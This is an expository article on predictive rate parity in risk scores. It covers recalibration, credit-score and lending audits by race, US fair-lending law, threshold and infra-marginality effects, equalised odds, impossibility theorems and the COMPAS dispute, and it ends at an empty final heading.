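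**Kernel smoothing** uses the estimated curve itself as the correction. DiCiccio and colleagues compute the curve at a grid of scores and join the points with straight lines. They prefer this method because it doesn't assume that the curve is rising or logistic, and because it works when the outcome is an amount as well as a yes or no. But it usually needs more data, blurs sudden jumps, and is biased at the ends of the scale, where all the neighbours are on one side. For the same evenly spread, calibrated score and a bandwidth of 0.05, it moves a score of 0 to about 0.04.

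An organisation that wants to keep a familiar scale can instead convert one group's scores to the other's scale. Each group A score s becomes the score s̃ at which group B has the same outcome rate, so f_B(s̃) = f_A(s). This works only if group B's curve reaches that rate, and s̃ is unique only if the curve keeps rising or keeps falling.

All of these corrections require knowing each person's group when scoring them. Hsu and colleagues developed methods that use group data only in training. The methods train the model to perform well on unfavourable mixtures of cases, so that large groups do not outweigh small ones. This improved the balance between accuracy and calibration in their benchmark, but it cannot remove group differences among people with identical features.

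### A credit score in use

The formula for VantageScore 4.0, a US credit score on which higher numbers mean lower risk, excludes race, income, address and age. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. Among people born between 1978 and 1985 who had a score of 650 in 2016, these shares fell at least 90 days behind on an account in the next four years:

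| Group | Share delinquent at a score of 650 |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 51% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |
| Parents in the lowest fifth by income | 54% |
| Parents in the highest fifth by income | 43% |

With this many people, differences of this size cannot be due to chance. The ordering by race was the same across the range of scores and among people who had no late payments on file in 2016. At age 25, Black people were 23% more likely to become delinquent than white people with the same score. The difference narrowed by age 30, as the score included more repayment history, but never disappeared.

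The credit score understated the difference in delinquency between Black and white Americans, which is the opposite of the violation many people would expect. In 2020 the average score was 621 for Black Americans and 719 for white Americans. Bakker and colleagues estimate that adding the predictive information in race, with repayment behaviour unchanged, would widen this gap from about 100 points to about 130. Recalibrating the score by group would therefore make it harder for many Black borrowers to get credit.

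Many of the delinquencies in the audit were unpaid phone, utility and medical bills, so it does not directly measure how often people default on new loans. The score is also designed to predict delinquency over two years, while the audit followed people for four. Other researchers have reached different conclusions for narrower populations, and Bakker and colleagues cite one study that found no such bias among mortgage applicants.

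In 2022, the company behind the score reported that the score showed no racial bias, based on a study that inferred race from the racial make-up of ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and found that the ZIP code method was the main reason for the disagreement. Part of the problem is that averaging over racially mixed areas shrinks the gap between groups. Suppose one area is 60% Black and another 10%, everyone else is white, and the delinquency rates at a score of 650 are 61% for Black people and 47% for white people, as in the table. The areas' rates at that score would then be 55.4% and 48.4%, so the 14-point gap between Black and white people would appear as a 7-point gap between the areas.

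Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found a similar pattern in defaults on actual loans. They studied 79,251 three-year personal loans from a US online lending platform that sets its prices automatically. The platform withheld its risk score, so they trained their own model on the same features, without race or gender. Their model underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women.

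They also checked the platform's own score indirectly. Interest rates should rise with estimated risk, so if the score has parity, people who pay the same rate should default about equally often. But at the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. The lender's annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men, which suggests that women were paying too much for their level of risk.

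Adding race and gender to the model made it well calibrated for every group, although a standard measure of how well it ranked borrowers barely changed, from 0.665 to 0.667. Coots and colleagues estimate that lending on this basis would lower the approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raise it by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. The researchers had to infer race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names, because lenders are not allowed to collect this information for most non-mortgage loans. Such guesses tend to understate racial disparities, so the true gaps may be larger.

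### What US credit law allows

A US lender could not legally recalibrate a score by race or sex. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars creditors from considering either one "in any aspect of a credit transaction", except where the law provides otherwise, according to CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, however, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over.

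Until 2026, a lender also had a legal reason to correct such a score. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice could be unlawful if it harmed a protected group without a sufficient business justification. Coots and colleagues argued that price differences unrelated to risk, such as those they found, could qualify as disparate impact. The CFPB then amended Regulation B to remove this form of liability under the Act. The final rule appeared on April 22, 2026 and took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

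The amended regulation still covers neutral criteria that a lender uses as proxies for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis. A lender that deliberately added a proxy for race to correct its score could therefore also violate the regulation. A lender could still look for new features that predict repayment in their own right, but Coots and colleagues could not say which ones would close the gap or whether a lender could collect them.

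On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court over the amendment and two other changes to the regulation, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Even if the plaintiffs win and disparate-impact claims return, the ban on using race or sex in the score itself would remain.

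## What happens when a score becomes a yes-or-no decision

A threshold divides scores into two wide bins, one for everyone at or above it and one for everyone below. PPV is the outcome rate in the upper bin, and the false omission rate is the outcome rate in the lower one. Even if the groups have equal outcome rates at every score, their average rates within a bin can differ because their scores may be distributed differently within it. The same composition effect causes false alarms in an auditor's bins.

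### The same score at two thresholds

The score in the two-group example from the beginning has exact parity. Here is what happens when a decision-maker selects everyone who scores at least 0.5, or everyone who scores 0.8:

| | PPV, group A | PPV, group B | False omission rate, group A | False omission rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at 0.5 | 310/500 = 0.62 | 550/800 = 0.6875 | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/200 = 0.20 |
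| Cut at 0.8 | 160/200 = 0.80 | 400/500 = 0.80 | 250/800 = 0.3125 | 190/500 = 0.38 |

At either cut, parity holds in the bin that contains one score but fails in the bin that contains two. With the cut at 0.5, most of group B's selected members score 0.8 and most of group A's score 0.5, so group B has the higher PPV. With the cut at 0.8, parity fails among the people who are not selected, because the two groups again have different mixes of scores.

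Chouldechova notes that the one safe case is a score with only two values to begin with, because thresholding it merges nothing. Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, prove that no method of converting scores into decisions equalises PPV for every score that is calibrated within groups, and that the same is true of the false omission rate. They argue that a decision-maker with such a score still cannot ignore group membership, because the conversion "loses information" in different ways for different groups.

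The pattern in the table also appears in real data. In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), Baumann, Hannák and Heitz trained a model on the Broward County data and chose the best threshold for each of three hypothetical courts. The first court gave wrongful detention ten times as much weight as wrongful release. Its threshold was 0.85, and PPV was 0.92 for both white and non-white defendants, but their false omission rates were 0.38 and 0.46 respectively. The second court had the opposite priorities and a threshold of 0.15. Its false omission rate was 0.11 for both groups, but the PPVs were 0.42 and 0.50. The third court weighted the two errors equally, and both measures differed between the groups.

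The same model can pass or fail a test of PPV parity depending on which cutoff the court chooses. Chouldechova found roughly equal PPVs for COMPAS at cutoffs of 4 and above in the population she studied, but that doesn't show they would be equal at a lower cutoff.

### Infra-marginality

In 1957, long before the debate about algorithms, the economist Gary Becker proposed detecting discrimination by comparing success rates, a method now called the outcome test. If a bank's minority borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank has presumably held minority applicants to a higher standard. Researchers have since applied the test to hiring, publishing and especially policing, where a search succeeds if it finds contraband.

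The outcome test compares PPVs, so it has the problem described above. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. The police search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers, so the outcome test indicates bias against Black drivers, even though the police applied the same threshold to everyone.

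Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The marginal cases, people right at the threshold, show what standard the decision-maker applies. The average also includes people well above the threshold, and their number and risk depend on the group's risk distribution, not on the standard.

The obvious fix is to compare only the marginal cases. DiCiccio and colleagues call a decision rule with threshold t marginal outcome fair if

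f_A(t) = f_B(t).

The two-group example passes with the threshold at 0.5, because half of the people who score 0.5 have the outcome in each group. A score with predictive rate parity passes at every threshold where both groups have members. A score can pass at one threshold t without having parity, because the curves could agree at t and differ everywhere else, but this may not matter for a single yes-or-no decision. If the outcome rate rises with the score in both groups, correcting the curves elsewhere would not change who is selected.

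If a score fails predictive rate parity, DiCiccio and colleagues suggest giving each group its own threshold, chosen so that the outcome rates at the two thresholds match. They point out that this is equivalent to calibrating the score by group and then using one threshold for everyone. This restores a common standard, but if the score already has parity, using separate thresholds to equalise PPV usually means holding the groups to different standards.

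The marginal test is harder to run than the outcome test. A lender sees no outcomes below its threshold, so DiCiccio and colleagues estimate the outcome rate at t from people at or just above it. When the outcome rate rises with the score, this estimate tends to be slightly too high, and more so for a group whose rate rises more steeply. The test also needs people near the threshold, and the drivers example has none. Comparing the least suspicious drivers the police searched would repeat the original mistake.

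Human decisions pose a further difficulty because nobody records the officer's estimate of the risk. Simoiu and colleagues built a statistical model that infers both the distribution of risk and the search threshold for each group. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. The average inferred thresholds were 15% for white drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. The raw search success rates were 32%, 29% and 19% respectively, so the difference between white and Black drivers had seemed small.

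In Raleigh the two methods gave opposite results. Searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which under the outcome test would indicate bias against white drivers. The inferred thresholds were 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which indicates bias against Black drivers. One plausible reason for the difference is that officers more often saw contraband in plain view when they stopped Black drivers. Those easy cases would raise the success rate whatever threshold officers applied.

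The inferred thresholds depend on an assumed shape for the risk distributions. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the results are sensitive to this assumption and that the data alone cannot determine which shape is correct. In their much simpler test, they infer a stricter standard for a group only if it has both a lower selection rate and a higher success rate.

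They prove that this conclusion is correct if the ratio of one group's members to the other's only rises or only falls as risk increases. The two-group example meets this condition, with 0.4, 1 and 2.5 members of group B for each member of group A at the three scores. At the 0.5 cut, group B has the higher PPV, so the outcome test alone would suggest that group B faces a stricter standard. But the rule selects 80% of group B and only 50% of group A, so the combined test correctly gives no indication of a stricter standard.

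The condition can fail when risk is easier to judge in one group. Gaebler and Goel construct a case in which using the same 50% threshold for both groups gives one group a lower lending rate (38% against 50%) and a higher repayment rate (67% against 62%), so their test would wrongly indicate discrimination. In data on lending, law school, bail and policing, they found the condition approximately held. Applied to 2.8 million police stops in California, the test indicated widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

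### Forcing PPV parity

A decision-maker may still want equal PPVs, perhaps because a regulator or critic will check them. With the cut at 0.5, a lottery can equalize them. The decision-maker selects all 200 members of group A who score 0.8, but only a random 40% of the 300 who score 0.5. Group A then has 320 selected members, of whom 160 + 60 = 220 have the outcome, so its PPV is 220/320 = 0.6875, the same as group B's.

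The lottery turns away 180 members of group A with a score of 0.5, while every member of group B with that score gets through. It also raises group A's false omission rate from 0.20, which matched group B's, to 190/680, or about 0.28. The lottery therefore makes one rate equal across the groups but makes the other unequal.

How much the lottery hurts a decision-maker depends on how bad each kind of error is for them. If both are equally bad, the lottery does no harm, because a person who scores 0.5 is equally likely to turn out either way. But the hypothetical lender of Baumann and colleagues earns 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so it wants to lend whenever the chance of repayment exceeds 0.3. Each of the 180 refused loans was worth 2 on average, so the lottery costs the lender 360 out of an expected profit of 4,700.

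It would be cheaper for this lender to lower group B's PPV to 0.62. It can do so by lending to 129 of the 200 members of group B who score 0.2, most of whom will default, at an average loss of 1 per loan. Changing either group's PPV can achieve parity, so the lender will choose whatever change costs least.

#### When the best candidates lose

Baumann and colleagues worked out which decision rule maximises the decision-maker's profit under PPV parity. For other common fairness criteria, that rule had always been a minimum score for each group. Under PPV parity it can be a maximum score, so that a group's lowest scorers get loans and its highest scorers do not.

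In their example, a large group has a repayment rate of 0.39 and another group, a tenth of its size, has a rate of 0.60. With a single threshold of 0.3, the PPVs are 0.51 and 0.63. Raising the large group's PPV much further would mean refusing many profitable loans, so the lender settles on a common PPV of 0.56. But lending to everyone in the small group would already give a PPV of 0.60. To bring it down to 0.56, the lender has to refuse some good borrowers, and refusing those most likely to repay lowers the PPV with the fewest loans lost. The lender therefore lends to everyone in the small group whose chance of repayment is at most 0.84 and refuses the rest.

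If the groups are the same size, the best rule again sets minimum scores, 0.44 for the group that repays less often and 0.08 for the other. This avoids the absurdity but may not be what supporters of the constraint intended, since the disadvantaged group now needs a much higher score. PPV parity had a similar effect in the Broward County data. In the court that most feared wrongful release, it moved the threshold from 0.15 to 0.27 for white defendants and to 0.05 for everyone else, so the court would detain almost every non-white defendant.

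Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, found a condition that rules out maximum scores under PPV parity, which they call predictive parity. The condition concerns the single threshold that would be best without any fairness constraint. If every group's PPV at that threshold is at least as high as the highest base rate of any group, then every optimal rule with PPV parity sets a minimum score for each group, possibly with a lottery among people exactly at the minimum.

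The two-group example meets the condition, because 0.62 is above 0.59. The example with the small group fails it, because 0.51 is below 0.60. The version with equal groups has the same rates and also fails, but minimum scores are still optimal there. So when the condition fails, minimum scores may or may not be optimal. The condition always holds when the threshold is at least as high as every base rate, as it may be when a university has few places or a lender has a lot to lose from defaults.

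Zeng and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the condition fails and the group with the low PPV makes up a large enough share of the population, then, under a mild technical assumption, no optimal rule sets a minimum score for each group. Their algorithm first checks whether the condition holds and recommends a different fairness measure if it doesn't.

### Equalising both rates

Parity of the decision, as opposed to the score, requires equal PPVs and equal false omission rates. After the lottery, the false omission rates were 0.28 for group A and 0.20 for group B. One way to close this gap is to raise group B's rate to 0.28 by refusing about 39 of its 800 selected members at random. Group B's PPV would stay at 0.6875, because a random draw leaves the mix of selected members unchanged. About 24 of the 39 score 0.8 and would be refused while others in their own group who score 0.5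 are selected, and nobody in either group would gain.

Baumann and colleagues show that this kind of result is typical. For scores spread continuously between 0 and 1, the best rule that satisfies both parities gives a yes to some people and a no to others with higher scores, in all but one of the groups. The exception is when the groups happen to reach the same pair of rates with ordinary thresholds.

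#### Leaving some decisions to someone else

Canetti and colleagues avoid the problem by using a rule that makes no decision for some people. In the two-group example, suppose it makes no decision for 300 members of group A who score 0.2 and 300 members of group B who score 0.8. Each group then has 200, 300 and 200 people left at the three scores. The distributions are identical, so any threshold gives the two groups the same PPV, false omission rate and error rates.

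The rule has now left 30% of each group undecided, and the score was most informative about these people. Someone still has to decide their cases. Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that equal rates among the people the rule did decide on guarantee nothing about the process as a whole, though they suggest the approach could be defensible if the second decision-maker never errs.

#### The best rule that decides every case

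Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, give an exact solution to the problem for settings where every case needs a decision. They assume a score that is calibrated within groups and has finitely many values. A decision rule may use only the score, the group and chance.

Start with one group, with base rate π. Suppose a rule selects a share μ of the group and has a PPV of p and a false omission rate of q. The base rate is the average of the two outcome rates:

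π = μp + (1 − μ)q.

If a higher PPV goes with being selected, p must be above π and q below it. Fixing μ and p also fixes q, and raising p lowers q. So for each selection rate there is a single best rule, the one with the highest PPV. It selects people from the top score down until it has filled its quota, with a lottery at the last score if there is not room for everyone. If that last score is s_k, the resulting PPV is

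p = s_k + c_k/μ, where c_k = Σ P(sᵢ)(sᵢ − s_k), summed over all scores above s_k.

Group A's lottery was such a rule. It selected 32% of the group, and the last score it selected from was 0.5. So c_k = 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.06, and p = 0.5 + 0.06/0.32 = 0.6875.

A rule can reach worse pairs by ignoring the score with some probability and instead selecting the person at random with probability μ. The more often it does this, the closer both p and q move to π. The best pairs therefore form the edge of a feasible region that includes every pair between that edge and the point (π, π). With p on the horizontal axis and q on the vertical axis, the edge runs flat at the lowest score, rises along a series of curved arcs and ends in a vertical line at the highest score. The corners where these pieces meet are the ordinary thresholds.

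A rule with parity must give both groups the same pair, so when both groups' regions are drawn on the same graph, the pair must lie where they overlap. At each p, the lower edge of the overlap is the higher of the two groups' lower edges. Benger and Ligett prove that the rule with the lowest expected loss always lies on the edge of the overlap. Their algorithm follows this edge piece by piece, solving a quadratic equation wherever the two groups' curves might cross.

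These are three points on the edge for the two-group example:

| PPV and false omission rate in both groups | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 and 0.20 | everyone at 0.5 and 0.8 | everyone at 0.5 and 0.8, and 129 of 200 at 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.71 and 0.29 | everyone at 0.8, and 86 of 300 at 0.5 | everyone at 0.8, and 214 of 300 at 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.80 and 0.38 | 71 of 200 at 0.8 | everyone at 0.8 | 67% |

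The middle row is where the two curves cross, and it is as accurate as the unconstrained rule. The first row is best for the lender with the threshold of 0.3. That lender would have picked the same rule for PPV parity alone, and the rule also happens to equalise the false omission rates.

Sometimes the regions do not overlap, and the only rules left are degenerate ones, which select everyone or nobody in at least one group. At the extreme, a rule that selects all of group B and none of group A satisfies the definition vacuously, since the two groups never get the same decision. Benger and Ligett warn that the overlap shrinks as the number of groups grows, so exact parity will often be unattainable with many groups.

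#### Results on three datasets

Benger and Ligett compared their most accurate rule with a single threshold of 1/2 on credit scores, COMPAS scores and census data. The outcome is avoiding default in the credit data and earning more than $50,000 a year in California in the census data.

| | Credit (white / Black) | COMPAS (white / Black) | Income (men / women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV, single threshold | 0.9101 / 0.7854 | 0.6611 / 0.6807 | 0.7961 / 0.7600 |
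| False omission rate, single threshold | 0.1980 / 0.1289 | 0.3273 / 0.3620 | 0.1728 / 0.1400 |
| PPV, new rule | 0.9116 | 0.6446 | 0.7758 / 0.7768 |
| False omission rate, new rule | 0.2346 | 0.3346 | 0.1545 / 0.1549 |
| Accuracy, single threshold | 0.8819 | 0.6629 | 0.8190 |
| Accuracy, new rule | 0.8676 | 0.6563 | 0.8167 |

Accuracy falls by only 1.4, 0.7 and 0.2 percentage points. But accuracy is an average, and who gets selected can change much more. In the credit example, the new false omission rate is higher than either of the old ones. The equation for the base rate then implies that the rule approves fewer people in both groups. Black applicants face a higher threshold than before. No threshold works for white applicants, so the rule has to make some of their decisions at random.

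For COMPAS, the new rule flags every Black defendant with a score of at least 5, and the closest ordinary threshold for white defendants is 6. If the base rates are about 51% and 39%, as in Chouldechova's data, the share of Black defendants flagged rises by about ten percentage points and the share of white defendants flagged falls by about one point. Baumann and colleagues found the same tendency with a different model and different constraints.

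The credit and COMPAS results are exact because Benger and Ligett worked from summary data and treated the scores as perfectly calibrated. For COMPAS, they gave each score the outcome rate of both races combined, so parity holds by construction. The income data are a more realistic test. They trained a model, calibrated it separately for men and women with 100 bins each, measured the results on new people, and repeated this for 100 random splits of the data. The average PPV gap fell from 0.0361 to 0.0048, and the average gap in false omission rates fell from 0.0329 to 0.0037.

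The remaining gaps come from imperfect calibration. If no calibrated score is off by more than ε, each group's rate can be off by at most ε, so neither gap can exceed 2ε. The actual gaps were usually far smaller. Even with a tenth of the calibration data, they typically stayed below one percentage point.

### Whether to ask for parity of scores or of decisions

Under the most accurate rule for the two-group example, a person with a score of 0.5 has a two in seven chance of selection in group A and a five in seven chance in group B. The score means the same thing in both groups, and the rule treats them differently only to make the two averages equal. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from equal treatment, which is the main argument for predictive rate parity. The rule would also be illegal in US lending if the groups were races.

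That favours requiring parity of scores and then applying one threshold. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, identify two views of this approach in earlier work. On one view, equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about people, not how to act towards them, so it cannot settle whether a decision is fair. On the other, calibrated scores with a common threshold do matter to how we should act, because they hold everyone to the same standard of expected harm or benefit. A parole board that follows this rule never releases one person while keeping another of equal risk in prison.

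Loi and Heitz think that whether a lack of predictive rate parity is discriminatory depends on how the scores are used. They describe a recommendation system whose scores lack parity and leave one group worse off, which they count as discrimination. In a second case, the scores also lack parity, but they see no discrimination because no group is worse off as a result. Judging scores this way requires knowing what happens to people after they are scored.

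Parity of the decision matters for the same reason as parity of the score in one situation, when the next person sees only the yes-or-no result. A judge may see only "high risk" on a form, or an employer may learn only that a candidate passed, so the label serves as the score. With the cut at 0.5, "high risk" would mean a 62% chance of the outcome for group A and 69% for group B, which would give the reader a reason to take group into account. Equalising the two rates would remove that reason, but it would require a lottery that treats some people with the same score differently. Showing the reader the original score would also remove it, without a lottery.

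## How it differs from equalised odds

Predictive rate parity compares outcomes across groups among people with the same score, whereas equalised odds compares the decisions received by people with the same outcome. A decision rule satisfies equalised odds when the true positive rate, P(D=1 | Y=1), and the false positive rate, P(D=1 | Y=0), are each the same in every group.

Equalised odds has a counterpart for scores, which many papers call separation. It requires the score S to be independent of group G given the outcome Y (S ⊥ G | Y), so that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in each group. This is equivalent to equalised odds at every threshold. Predictive rate parity instead requires the outcome to be independent of group given the score (Y ⊥ G | S). A score can satisfy one condition exactly and be far from satisfying the other.

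### Error rates in the two-group example

The score in the two-group example has exact parity and is calibrated within groups. These are its error rates when a decision-maker selects everyone who scores at least 0.5:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 310/410 = 0.756 | 550/590 = 0.932 |
| False positive rate | 190/590 = 0.322 | 250/410 = 0.610 |

If the people selected are detained, members of group B who would not reoffend are almost twice as likely to be jailed as their counterparts in group A, even though people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend in either group.

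The difference comes from where the people without the outcome sit on the scale. In group A, 400 of those 590 people score 0.2, safely below the cut. In group B, only 160 of 410 do. In general, with p_g for the base rate,

P(S=s | Y=0, G=g) = P(S=s | G=g) × (1 − f_g(s)) / (1 − p_g).

Predictive rate parity makes f_g(s) the same in both groups but lets the other two terms differ. Raising the threshold to 0.8 doesn't help much, because the false positive rates fall to 0.068 and 0.244, which makes the gap smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio.

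Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalised odds, showed that selecting some people at random can equalise the true and false positive rates for an existing score. In this example, the most accurate way is to select everyone who scores 0.8, plus a random 262 of the 300 members of group A who score 0.5 and 38 of the 300 in group B. The true positive rate is then 0.71 and the false positive rate 0.29 in both groups. Overall accuracy stays at 71%, because a decision about someone who scores 0.5 is right half the time whether or not they are selected.

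The lottery gives people with the same score an 87% chance of selection in one group and a 13% chance in the other. It also widens the gap between the groups' PPVs, from 0.62 and 0.69 to 0.63 and 0.78. The most accurate rule with equal PPVs and equal false omission rates favoured the opposite group, selecting more people with a score of 0.5 from group B than from group A. In this example, reducing the gap in either error rates or predictive values widens the gap in the other.

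### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova found an equation that accounts for this conflict. Take a group with base rate p. True positives make up a share p × TPR of the group, and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Hence

(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Writing FNR for the false negative rate, 1 − TPR, and rearranging gives

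FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

For group A with the cut at 0.5, the equation gives a false positive rate of 0.41/0.59 × 0.38/0.62 × 0.756 = 0.322, as in the table. The equation follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds for any decision that has some true positives, whether a formula or a person made it.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates can differ only through the term p/(1 − p), which increases with the base rate p. With base rates of 0.41 in group A and 0.59 in group B, the false positive rate in group B would have to be about 2.1 times the rate in group A.

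Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, show that PPV parity and equalised odds are compatible even when base rates differ, if a decision has no true positives or no false positives. For example, a court that detained only people who were certain to reoffend would have a PPV of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group. If it missed half the reoffenders in each group, it would meet both criteria without being a perfect classifier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is therefore slightly too strict in listing equal base rates and a perfect classifier as the only exceptions.

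The court satisfies both equalised odds and predictive rate parity only if we compare PPVs alone. Among the people it releases, the reoffence rate would be higher in the group with the higher base rate. Predictive rate parity for a decision also requires equal false omission rates, so when base rates differ, a decision can satisfy both criteria only if we can infer every person's outcome from it with certainty.

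### The theorem for calibrated scores

Chouldechova's equation concerns a yes-or-no decision. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores, with no threshold involved. They use three conditions:

- calibration within groups
- the same average score in each group among people with the outcome
- the same average score in each group among people without it

Balance for the positive and negative classes requires people with the same outcome to have the same average score in each group. It is weaker than separation, which requires the whole distribution of their scores to match. Calibration within groups is stricter than predictive rate parity.

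The proof uses the sum of the scores in each group. Suppose a group has N members, of whom μ have the outcome. If ten members score 0.8, their scores add up to 8, and by calibration 8 of them are expected to have the outcome. The same holds at every score, so the group's total score is μ.

Now count the total another way. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. The total is also (N − μ)x + μy. Setting the two totals equal and dividing by N gives

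(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold in both groups only if y = 1, which makes x = 0. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so everyone with the outcome must score exactly 1 and everyone without it exactly 0.

The theorem therefore has two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. With equal base rates, a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all three conditions, although it cannot tell people apart. A more informative score may still fail to meet them. Suppose half of group A scores 0.2 and the other half scores 0.8, while everyone in group B scores 0.5. If the score is calibrated, both base rates are 0.5, but people with the outcome have an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

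In the two-group example, the scores add up to 410 in group A and 590 in group B, matching the number of people with the outcome in each group. The scores of people without the outcome add up to 187 in both groups. Group A has 590 such people and group B has 410, so their average scores are 0.32 in group A and 0.46 in group B. Among people with the outcome, the average scores are 0.54 in group A and 0.68 in group B.

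#### Parity without calibration

This proof does not cover a score like the PSA's, which could have parity without being a probability, because the scores would not add up to μ. Smola and Smola cover this case, using separation in place of balance. They first replace each score with the outcome rate that the groups share at that score, which makes it calibrated within groups. If people with the same outcome had the same distribution of scores in each group before this change, they still do afterwards, so their average scores are equal across groups. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues then applies, so every new score must be 0 or 1.

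The three results use different versions of each criterion:

| Result | Condition on outcomes | Condition on errors | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova | PPV parity | Equalised odds for the same decision | Equal base rates, no true positives or no false positives |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Calibration within groups | Equal average scores among people with the same outcome | Equal base rates or perfect prediction |
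| Smola and Smola | Predictive rate parity | Separation (equalised odds at every threshold) | Equal base rates or a score that reveals every outcome |

#### Approximate versions

Real scores meet these conditions only roughly, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that allowing a small tolerance doesn't remove the conflict. If a score comes within ε of all three conditions, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, and the approximation becomes exact as ε shrinks to zero.

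Smola and Smola give a more usable version, in which the permitted error is proportional to the tolerance. It rests on an exact equation. For a score that is calibrated within groups,

p_B × (y_B − y_A) + (1 − p_B) × (x_B − x_A) = (p_B − p_A) × (x_A + 1 − y_A).

The left-hand side is a weighted average of the two gaps in average score. The last bracket on the right measures how inaccurate the score is for group A. It is 0 for perfect prediction and 1 for a score that gives everyone the group's base rate. In the two-group example the bracket is 0.773, and both gaps are 0.18 × 0.773 = 0.139. A calibrated score could bring both gaps down to 0.01 only if the bracket fell to 0.056. No tool for predicting reoffending is close to that accurate.

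### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues, in *Machine Bias* (2016), reported for the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. They had obtained scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They treated scores of 1 to 4 as low risk and 5 to 10 as higher risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, which cover the same 6,150 Black and white defendants that Chouldechova studied:

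| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1,901/3,696 = 51% | 966/2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| PPV | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |
| False omission rate | 532/1,522 = 35% | 461/1,600 = 29% |

Angwin and colleagues based their charge of bias on error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low-risk label.

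Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, responded by pointing to PPV parity, meaning that a higher-risk label was right about equally often for both races. It argued that unequal error rates were a natural result of applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups with different score distributions.

#### The case that COMPAS was unbiased

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), used a test much closer to predictive rate parity. They followed the standards for educational and psychological tests, as Cleary had done with regression lines in the 1960s. Using data on 5,278 defendants, they predicted rearrest from the COMPAS score, age and gender, and then added race. Race made no significant difference (the odds ratio was 1.09), and the slope of the relationship between score and rearrest was about the same for both races. Because the model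 adjusts for age and gender, this is not exactly a test of parity at each score.

Their simple comparison by risk category needs no such adjustment:

| COMPAS category | Black defendants rearrested | White defendants rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 35% | 29% |
| Medium (5–7) | 56% | 53% |
| High (8–10) | 75% | 73% |

The gap in the low category is more than three standard errors from zero. But some of it is probably a composition effect, because that category pools four scores, and white defendants' scores clustered towards the bottom of the scale while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly.

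Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium and high scores together. When they counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio rose from about 1.9 to 2.9. Their reanalysis therefore reproduces the disparity ProPublica found, though they dispute whether such a disparity is evidence of bias.

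Another of their objections does not depend on the choice of criterion. The COMPAS recidivism scale was meant for people on probation or parole, and ProPublica tested it on people awaiting trial. But Broward County was also using it on people awaiting trial, so the results still apply to the tool as the county used it.

#### How both sides could be right

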